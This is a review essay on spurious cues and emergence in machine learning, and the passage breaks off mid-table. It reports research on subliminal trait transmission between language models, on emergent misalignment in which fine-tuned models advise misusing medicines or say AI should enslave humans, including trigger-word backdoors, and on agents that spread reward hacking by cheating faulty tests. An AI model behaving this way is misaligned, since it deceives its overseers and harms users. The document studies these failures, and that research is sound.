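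The traces can also change which category a picture gets. Ramos and colleagues gave each test picture the category of the training pictures with the most similar embeddings. Accuracy rose when only the training pictures in the correct category had the same compression as the test picture. It fell when the pictures in the wrong categories had the matching compression, because similar compression made embeddings more alike than similar subjects did. When compression varied at random, accuracy was only slightly lower than when all pictures had the same compression.

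So compression does little harm unless it correlates with the category, just as gravel does no harm if tanks and trucks stand on it equally often. The researchers describe their matched arrangements as extreme, but such arrangements could arise by accident, for instance if someone collected all the pictures of one category from a single website that compresses its files in a particular way.

In a second test, which involved no artificial processing, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone (almost always a recent one) and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find its partner among many others. Every encoder did worse when the other photographs came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder that was almost perfect in the easier condition fell below 85% accuracy, so more than one time in seven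 it ranked a picture of something else above a near-identical picture of the same subject.

The training method seems to explain part of the problem. Encoders trained without labels or text were the least affected, and their training usually includes random changes to the colour and sharpness of images. When Ramos and colleagues retrained a text-paired encoder with such changes, its embeddings contained much less information about processing and somewhat less about the camera. These changes can't be the whole explanation, since the encoder SigLIP was trained without them and its embeddings still contain relatively little information about compression.

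### Preferences in lists of numbers

Text that seems to have no relevant content can also carry cues that people cannot perceive. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a language model that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in a strict format. Then they further trained the original model, without the instruction about owls, on these numbers. They call the model that produced the numbers the teacher and the one trained on them the student.

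When asked for their favourite animal or tree, such students named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). For students of a teacher with no favourite, the figure was 12%. Computer code and written-out mathematical reasoning also transmitted traits. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that tended to give harmful answers gave harmful answers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

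Cloud and colleagues read many of the sequences and found no sign of the traits. They also asked language models to look for signs, but the models could not find them reliably. A further result suggested that the cue depended on the base models rather than on a hidden meaning in the numbers. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had developed both from the same earlier model. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, states that the teacher and student must have the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

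A theorem in the paper helps to explain why a shared starting point matters. Its core is easiest to see for a student that learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let θ₀ be the parameters with which both models start, and suppose that the teacher's training moves them by a small amount d. On any input x, the teacher's output then changes by about Jd, where J is a matrix giving the effect of each parameter on each output. The student, still at θ₀, takes one training step to bring its output on x closer to the teacher's. That step is approximately

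s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two movements together shows whether they point in similar directions:

s · d = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever training has changed the teacher's output on x. The input x could be a list of numbers, a poem or random noise. When the student imitates the teacher on x, it moves partly in the direction the teacher moved when it acquired the preference for owls. If the student had started with different parameters from the teacher, the difference between their outputs would mostly reflect their different starting points, and moving the student by d might have a completely different effect.

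The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps continue in the same direction. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined this with a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits in the normal way. The student started with the same parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Its training included no images of digits, but it could then identify 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

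On about 78% of training steps, the student's movement pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. But when Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10%, while it learned to match the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the theorem describes the right mechanism, at least in a very small network.

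### Transfer between different models

The theorem shows that a shared starting point is enough for some transfer, but not that one is necessary, and later experiments have given mixed results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters in words answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers improved a student based on the same model by 16.8 percentage points at letter counting. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

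In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for weaker effects. They used small models that differ in known ways and trained a very large number of students with various settings. They then counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
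| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting parameters but training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these percentages are far above chance, so transfer does not strictly require a shared starting point, though one makes the effect much larger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed very long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so it may have little bearing on normal practice. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also reports weak transfer through numbers between different base models.

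The main result of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) is that the training method strongly affects whether a student model picks up its teacher's preferences, even when the models are identical. After training on the same 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a student whose parameters could all change freely named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. A student trained through a very small add-on, which allows only a narrow range of changes, did so 87% of the time. The paper also reports that the effect weakens or disappears if the general instructions given to the student differ between training and testing.

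Ordinary prose transmits preferences between model families much more easily. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Google's Gemma 3 answered open-ended questions while favouring a subject such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. Researchers removed every answer that mentioned the subject, even indirectly, but models from the Qwen and OLMo families still acquired the preference from the remaining answers. This is probably a different phenomenon, since Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often identify the subject by reading such texts carefully. The cue seems to be a faint ordinary meaning spread over many answers, which any competent model can pick up, rather than a pattern that works only for models with matching parameters.

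### What "cannot perceive" should mean

The prose experiments raise a difficulty for the whole notion, because a cue that careful readers can find may never have been imperceptible. People can also do better than expected with altered pictures. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose the label a computer would probably give an adversarial image. For most of the images, they chose correctly well above chance. Pfungst, too, could see von Osten's head move once he knew where to look.

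Averaging across a dataset can reveal a hidden preference even when no single answer looks suspicious. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted each answer in a filtered dataset into an embedding, subtracted the embedding of a normal answer to the same question, averaged the results, and looked for the words closest to this average. For one dataset with a hidden preference for the United Kingdom, these words included "telly", "bloke" and "chap". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 at identifying the hidden subjects when a clean version of the teacher was available for comparison, and 0.46 when the teacher was unknown.

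People can detect part of the cue even in the number sequences. Tang and colleagues generated random sequences that contained each number as often as the biased teacher's sequences did. In three Pythia models, these preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, so much of the cue was in simple frequencies that anyone could count. In OLMo models, they preserved only 5% to 36%. Someone counting would learn that some numbers were too common, but not that this had anything to do with an elephant or a dog. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that searches for a written instruction matching the hidden trait. When applied to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the method recovered instructions that reflected the trait.

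The term "imperceptible" is more useful when defined relative to the people who have to check a model's output. A cue is imperceptible to them if they cannot tell whether it is present, given the training, tools and time they have when they decide. On this definition, slight JPEG compression is imperceptible to a doctor looking at a scan but perceptible to an engineer with the right software, and a hospital could make it perceptible to the doctor by installing that software. If the definition allowed every possible instrument, no cue that a model uses would be imperceptible, because the model itself is an instrument that responds to the cue. If it allowed no training or equipment, the term would cover many cues that a competent specialist could check in a minute.

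Even with the right instrument, people have to suspect a cue before they will measure it. Measuring a file's compression is easy, but nobody will do it for a misclassified photograph unless they already think compression might matter.

A radiologist needs to know whether race influenced a model's diagnosis. Running Gichoya and colleagues' network beside the diagnostic model would not show this, because the network only predicts each patient's race, which the hospital could learn by asking the patient. Training radiologists to see what the network responds to might help more, but nobody yet knows what to teach them.

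## What “emergent” means when said of a trained model

When researchers call something about a trained model emergent, they can mean at least three things: a sudden ability, which larger models have and small models of the same kind lack; an unrequested property, which training produced although nobody specified it; or a group behaviour, which several models show together and none shows alone. Each needs its own evidence, since a model could, for instance, acquire an unrequested property gradually and with no other model involved.

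### Abilities that appear in larger models

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*: it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a graph of performance against model size, the line stays close to chance and then rises steeply.

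Three-digit addition is a clear case. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a language model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

Wei and colleagues also describe a guess that later proved wrong. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance without the suggested changes, but only at 540 billion parameters.

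### Whether the scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model with N parameters gets each digit of a sum right with probability

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so that p rises smoothly as N grows. If the answer has L digits, and we treat errors in different digits as independent, then

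share of answers entirely right ≈ p(N)^L

average number of wrong digits ≈ L(1 − p(N))

With five-digit answers, equal steps in p look very different under the two scores:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Answers entirely right | Average wrong digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The middle column seems to show an ability appearing suddenly, while the right-hand column shows steady progress. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model that gets 0.2% of sums right will probably get none of 200 right.

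Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, arithmetic improved smoothly rather than in jumps, and with more test questions even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. They also created a jump on purpose. Some small image networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cut-off.

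They say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that a smoother measure improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance, but pointed out that this did not let anyone predict the size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

Several replies question whether the smoother scores measure the right thing. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer (lower is better). On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence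 in option A scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model has used the question. According to Berti and colleagues, the 2024 paper also found that jumps on two standard knowledge tests still appeared under smoother scores.

There are also tasks that small models cannot do at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the design behind most language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has at least a certain number of layers. Changing the scoring rule would not enable a model with fewer layers to solve it.

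Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. They trained hundreds of small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that had mostly learned to add longer numbers and one that had mostly failed. The clusters remained when error was measured on a continuous scale. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A developer who trains one model of each size, as most do, might therefore see a jump or a smooth curve depending on the random seeds.

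So the scoring method produces some reported jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still describes the suddenness as contested. But the strict score may be the relevant one for someone who has to rely on the model, because a nearly correct dose or map coordinate can be useless. If a model becomes reliable over a narrow range of sizes, its users see an abrupt change even if its error per digit fell smoothly. The smooth score is more useful to the developer, who wants a warning before that happens.

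### A stricter test from the study of complex systems

Krakauer and colleagues think that neither side is discussing emergence. They note that physicists use the word for a system that has reorganised so that a simpler description is enough to predict what it does. For example, engineers can calculate how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without tracking any molecules. A sudden improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. A computer program that works only once its last line is in place also improves suddenly, and nobody calls that emergence.

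They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold: a new internal organisation as the system grows, a rapid transition like that of freezing water, compressed internal representations that the system uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the ability to apply what was learned on one task to different tasks. They are especially strict about language models because training adjusts every parameter to fit an enormous amount of human text, so an impressive ability may simply come from that text. To show otherwise, researchers have to look inside the model and find a simpler mechanism that explains the behaviour.

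*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the small Pythia language models, using ten training runs at each of five sizes. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run and generally earlier in the larger models. At the same point, the models developed particular attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier word counts when a model predicts the next one. When the researchers took a copy of a model saved just before the jump and imposed the attention patterns from just after it, the ability appeared early. This shows that the patterns cause the ability, which a graph of accuracy could not show, but not that they amount to a simpler description of the whole network.

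Others set a lower bar for emergence. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the dispute over scoring misses the point, because a network's abilities arise from cooperation among simple units that lack them. Similarly, McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and its parts lack, and says nobody has established that it must also be unpredictable or discontinuous. This definition is respectable but doesn't help much in judging a particular model. No single unit can tell a tank from a truck, so every image classifier's abilities would count as emergent, even if the classifier relied only on the gravel in the images.

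### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

The clearest case of an unrequested property comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on new examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of similar requests.

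The model's answers to questions about other things were surprising. When a user said they were bored, it suggested looking for expired medicines that might make them woozy. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

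Three control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, so the result differs from simply removing a model's safeguards. The most informative control used equally insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class. These models did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intention the training examples seem to imply matters more than the code itself.

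Some other explanations also failed. The effect occurred in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder that had not had the usual training to follow instructions and behave well, so such training can't be the sole cause. The effect did not depend on code either. The researchers told a model to be evil, had it generate number sequences, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 of them, leaving the instruction out of the training data. The owl experiments on subliminal learning used a similar method. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had the same format as the training examples.

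These rates depend on questions chosen for the test and on another copy of GPT-4o, which judged how harmful the answers were. Betley and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests may not predict harm in practice. Still, a rise from 0% to 20% is hard to attribute to the judge.

Betley and colleagues chose the word "emergent" partly because of how Wei and colleagues had used it, since the effect was nearly absent in weaker models. However, the effect is not a clean example of a sudden ability, because other researchers they cite found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, at rates that mostly increased with size. The word may fit better under the test that Krakauer and colleagues propose. Follow-up studies that Betley and colleagues review found that training on insecure code strengthens internal features, including one resembling a "toxic persona", that are also active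 on unrelated questions. Adding or subtracting such features changes how misaligned the model is. A single internal variable that accounts for bad advice on marriage, medicine and politics is at least the right kind of evidence for Krakauer and colleagues' test.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

A group of models can also behave in ways that testing each model alone would not reveal. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a particular test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. An agent cheated if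 its code passed the faulty test anyway.

In most experiments the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each program labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

| What the agent had in view | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
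| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it (almost always rejecting it) | 34% |
| Six neighbours in a network, none cheating | 2% |
| Six neighbours in a network, at least one cheating | 44% |

The last two rows come from 12 networks of 256 agents, in which Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached 12%.

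Agents with cheating neighbours may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the experiments that changed one thing at a time are better evidence of cause. In one, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The label clearly matters, but most agents still copied the cheat. Vaid suggests that the record also gives agents a method that works, since every honest program they see has failed.

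One exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. The habit also didn't always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But the figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and no agent cheated on the second problem in the large networks.

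The spread of cheating, in which one agent's cheat makes the next agent's more likely, is a behaviour that no member shows alone. Cheating itself is not, because some lone agents cheated from the start, and 30 of 68 cheated when Vaid merely told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Because cheating spreads, a developer who tested agents separately and measured a cheating rate of 7% would badly underestimate the rate in a team.

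### How emergence differs from spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a relation in the data, judged with a particular use in mind. Most of the tanks in the photographs stood on gravel before anyone trained a model. An emergent property belongs to a model or a group of models, so counting photographs can't reveal it. Either can occur without the other. An emergent ability such as adding three-digit numbers correctly doesn't depend on an accident in the data, and a very simple model can learn the gravel rule.

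The boundary is less clear for unrequested properties. Nobody asked the PASCAL classifier to rely on a source tag, but anyone who had noticed how often horse pictures had the tag could have predicted that the classifier would use it. It seems better to reserve "emergent" for properties that the makers could not readily have predicted from what they knew, though the term then depends partly on how carefully they had looked.

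The two phenomena combine when a model develops an unrequested ability to detect a cue and then relies on it. A correlation between file compression and disease does no harm while a model can't detect the compression. If a larger or differently trained model can, the unchanged dataset becomes a source of errors. Finding no such reliance in a small model is therefore weak evidence that its successor won't rely on the cue.

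Emergent misalignment can also depend on a cue. Betley and colleagues produced models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. They also found that asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in all of their insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected. A tester who asked ordinary questions in prose would have passed those models.

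### Is reading race from an X-ray emergent?

Gichoya and colleagues' networks surprised radiologists by identifying patients' self-reported race from X-rays, but this ability isn't a clear case of emergence under any of the definitions. The experiments compared different images and hospitals, not networks of increasing size, so they can't show whether the ability appears suddenly. Each network worked alone, so the ability isn't a group behaviour. It was also requested, because the researchers supplied race as the label and trained the networks to predict it, although they didn't specify the method. Nobody knows what that method is, so the ability doesn't pass Krakauer and colleagues' test either.

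By contrast, if a network trained only to find pneumonia had learned to distinguish patients by race, that would be an unrequested property, and probably an emergent one, because its developers would have had little reason to expect it. Those experiments do not prove that this happens.

Whether a correlation is spurious is a separate question. The link between the images and race held across hospitals, so it is not spurious for predicting race. The link between race and a diagnosis of pneumonia might well be, for example if one hospital in the training data treated both more Black patients and more severe cases. The pneumonia network would then detect race reliably but use it as an unreliable predictor of pneumonia, and testing how well it detects race would not reveal the error.

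## Why training favours unintended cues

Networks often rely on an unintended cue even when the intended one is perfectly reliable. For example, a pneumonia network that can detect race in an X-ray might use race even if the X-ray shows the disease clearly and a rule based on the disease would fit the training data at least as well. Part of the reason is that training adjusts the parameters in small steps, which depend on how strong and how simple a cue is as well as on how often it predicts the correct label.

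### Two cues in a linear model

Suppose each label y is +1 for a tank or −1 for a truck. The true cue, say a faint outline, is weak but always right: x₁ = 0.5y. The false cue x₂, say conspicuous gravel, is +2 or −2, and its sign agrees with the label 95% of the time. A linear model gives each cue a weight and adds them up,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers "tank" if s is positive. Logistic regression trains such a model by reducing the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)). The product ys is called the margin. It is positive when the answer is right, and larger the more confident the model is.

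Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, first moves each weight in proportion to the average of y times the cue:

true cue: 0.5

false cue: 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8

After one training step, the false cue has 3.6 times the weight of the true one, and the model misclassifies every example where the false cue is wrong.

Later steps correct this, because an example's influence on each step is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(ys)), which is largest for wrong answers. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where such training leads if some linear rule gets every training example right. The weights approach the direction of the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest pair of weights (measured by w₁² + w₂²) that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Here that requires

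0.5w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 for ordinary examples

0.5w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1 for exceptions

Adding the two lines gives w₁ ≥ 2, and w₁ = 2 with w₂ = 0 satisfies both. So the maximum-margin solution drops the false cue.

Training approaches this solution very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of the steps, the weights are roughly as follows:

| Training steps | Weight on true cue | Weight on false cue | False divided by true |
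| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.09 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 14.0 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.6 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

The weight on the false cue settles near ¼ ln(0.95/0.05), or 0.74, instead of falling to zero. The weight on the true cue grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps t, so the ratio of the false cue's weight to the true cue's shrinks only like 1/ln t. The model gets the exceptions wrong for about the first 950 steps. Even after 10,000 steps, a false cue slightly more than three times its usual size would outweigh the true one.

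Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove the same rate for a wider class of problems and show that a stronger false correlation slows the process. They also found the effect in neural networks. They made a training set in which a planted cue agreed with the label exactly half the time, then copied the agreeing pictures until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies left the maximum-margin solution unchanged, but networks trained on the larger set relied more on the planted cue. The slow rate depends on fixed-size steps. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that a linear model can converge much faster, at a rate of ln t/√t, if the steps grow to compensate for the shrinking gradients.

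If the training data contain no exceptions, only the first of the two constraints remains. Every training step then changes the weights of the true and false cues in the ratio 0.5 to 2, so the false cue keeps four times the weight of the true one however long training lasts. The model will misclassify every later case in which the false cue is wrong.

### A strong cue crowds out a weak one

In the version without exceptions, the true cue is a perfect predictor that gets very little weight. On its own it would need a weight of 2 to give a margin of 1. Beside a false cue of size c, its weight in the maximum-margin solution is

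w₁ = 0.5/(0.25 + c²)

which is about 0.12 when c is 2. The false cue quickly makes the answers right, and right answers have little influence on training. At a margin of 5, an example's influence is less than 1/70 of what it was at the start, so almost nothing is left to increase the weight of the true cue.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it precisely. Let s_i be the strength of cue i in the training data and z_j* the trained model's response to cue j. Cue i starves cue j if

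dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

so that strengthening one cue weakens the response to the other. The paper proves that a stronger cue starves a weaker one in a simplified model of very wide networks, provided that the two are linked in the data.

In a small experiment, researchers trained a network to separate two groups of points, and it used both their horizontal and vertical positions. When they moved the groups slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network stopped using the vertical position. Longer training and the usual methods against overfitting did not change this.

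The paper also returns to hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Adding a penalty on very confident outputs raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The pictures therefore contained enough information to recognise blond men, but ordinary training had not used it. The penalty needed careful tuning, with separate settings for each hair colour.

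Crowding out can also be useful, because ignoring weaker cues may protect against overfitting if the strong cue is still reliable where people use the model.

### Simple cues win over complex ones

How much a neural network relies on a cue depends on the cue's simplicity as well as its strength. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A cue that is positive for tanks and negative for trucks needs one piece. If the cue's values for tanks and trucks fall in seven alternating bands, the boundary needs six.

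One experiment used pictures with a handwritten digit above a photograph. One category paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Either half was enough to tell the categories apart, and a network trained on the photographs alone was right 95.4% of the time. Yet four standard networks trained on the combined pictures all used only the digit. Their answers didn't change when the photographs were swapped at random, but were no better than guessing when the digits were swapped.

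In a harsher test on artificial data, the simple cue could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of several seven-band cues could give 100%. The networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95%. The same networks reached 100% when the simple cue was removed, so they had enough capacity to learn the better rule. Training can therefore produce a rule that scores worse, even on ordinary held-out data, than another rule the network could have learned.

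Shah and colleagues built these data with a sharp contrast between simple and complex cues, and they only conjecture that the result holds more widely. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studies a more gradual contrast. It distinguishes how well a cue predicts the label from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. In its experiments, when one cue was right 90% of the time and another 85%, networks relied too much on the less accurate cue if it was 64 times as strong, and deeper networks did so more.

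Linear models were nearly unbiased in these tests, which seems to contradict the linear example. The results probably differ because both cues in the tests were noisy. When no rule gets every example right, logistic regression converges to finite weights, and a cue's size no longer affects how much it contributes to the answer.

Hermann and colleagues also made pictures containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, and found that a standard image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour was the better predictor of the label. This may help explain why models so often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a picture than the object does.

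*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises, so the two properties are not independent. Availability also depends on the network. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted shortcuts in pictures and compared several network designs. Convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, were less likely to rely entirely on the shortcut when trained at a low learning rate. Vision transformers, which split a picture into patches, made almost no use of the real features, especially when they lacked information about each patch's position.

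### Large models can memorise the exceptions

Training examples that contradict a false cue should steer a model away from it, since relying on the cue gives the wrong answer for them. But a model with enough parameters can memorise these exceptions one by one and keep using the cue for everything else.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explain this by how many examples a model must memorise under each rule. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs of tanks and trucks break the gravel rule, while a rule based on shape fails on 200 because the vehicles are blurry. A model that gets every training picture right must memorise 50 pictures if it uses gravel and 200 if it uses shape. Memorising requires larger weights and training tends towards small ones, so the model uses gravel. The researchers prove that the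 weights a linear model needs grow with the number of exceptions if it uses the false cue, and with the total number of examples if it uses a noisy true cue.

They tested this on the hair-colour photographs by training networks of different widths and giving rare groups extra weight in the training penalty. With the extra weight, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group in new pictures. The largest networks made no errors on the training pictures but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in new ones. The extra weight had little effect on these large networks, presumably because an example that a network has memorised adds almost nothing to the penalty, even when multiplied. Without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly.

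A model can rely on a false cue even when the true cue is perfect, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each with 300 numbers. One number, the true cue, always agreed with the label. Another, the false cue, was ten times as large and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but it was right less than 40% of the time on new data in which the false cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

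Puli and colleagues prove that, with noise in the data, the maximum-margin solution can depend more on the false cue than on the real one, unlike in the linear example, where it dropped the false cue. The model uses the random details of each exception to recognise it. With d noise numbers, this raises the margins of the exceptions in proportion to d but disturbs those of the other examples only in proportion to √d, so the model can fit the exceptions with relatively little effect on the rest. Their model had fewer parameters than training examples, so a developer can't rule out the problem just because a model is small.

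### Equal scores can hide different rules

These mechanisms make some rules more likely than others, but they don't always determine which one a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

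Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test pictures, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the copies. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

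Those tests measure robustness in general. An experiment with BERT, a language model, measured reliance on a known cue. Copies that differed only in their random seeds were about equally good at judging whether two sentences had similar meanings. But when sentences mentioned occupations, some copies relied heavily on the share of women in each job, and others much less.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the false cue adds information that the true cue lacks. In a coloured-digit test that *Gradient Starvation* also uses, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape can predict at most 75% of them. Colour predicts 80% to 90% in training, so the most accurate model for those data must use colour, and changing the random seed won't help. If identically trained models all fail in the same way, the data are more likely to be the cause. If only some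 fail, the data probably allowed a better rule that the training procedure didn't reliably find.

### An agent that searches because of a tag

The same thing can happen when a model learns from rewards instead of labels. Yang and colleagues trained their tool-using language model by reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each question, and training made the more successful ones more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, for which a web search is useful, and half were mathematics problems, for which running code is more useful. The researchers used different cues in separate runs, attaching each cue to all of the factual questions.

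They then gave each trained model the same mathematics problems with and without the cue, so any difference in how often the model searched was due to the cue.

| Cue attached to factual questions | Searches on hard problems, without and with the cue | Searches on school problems, without and with the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
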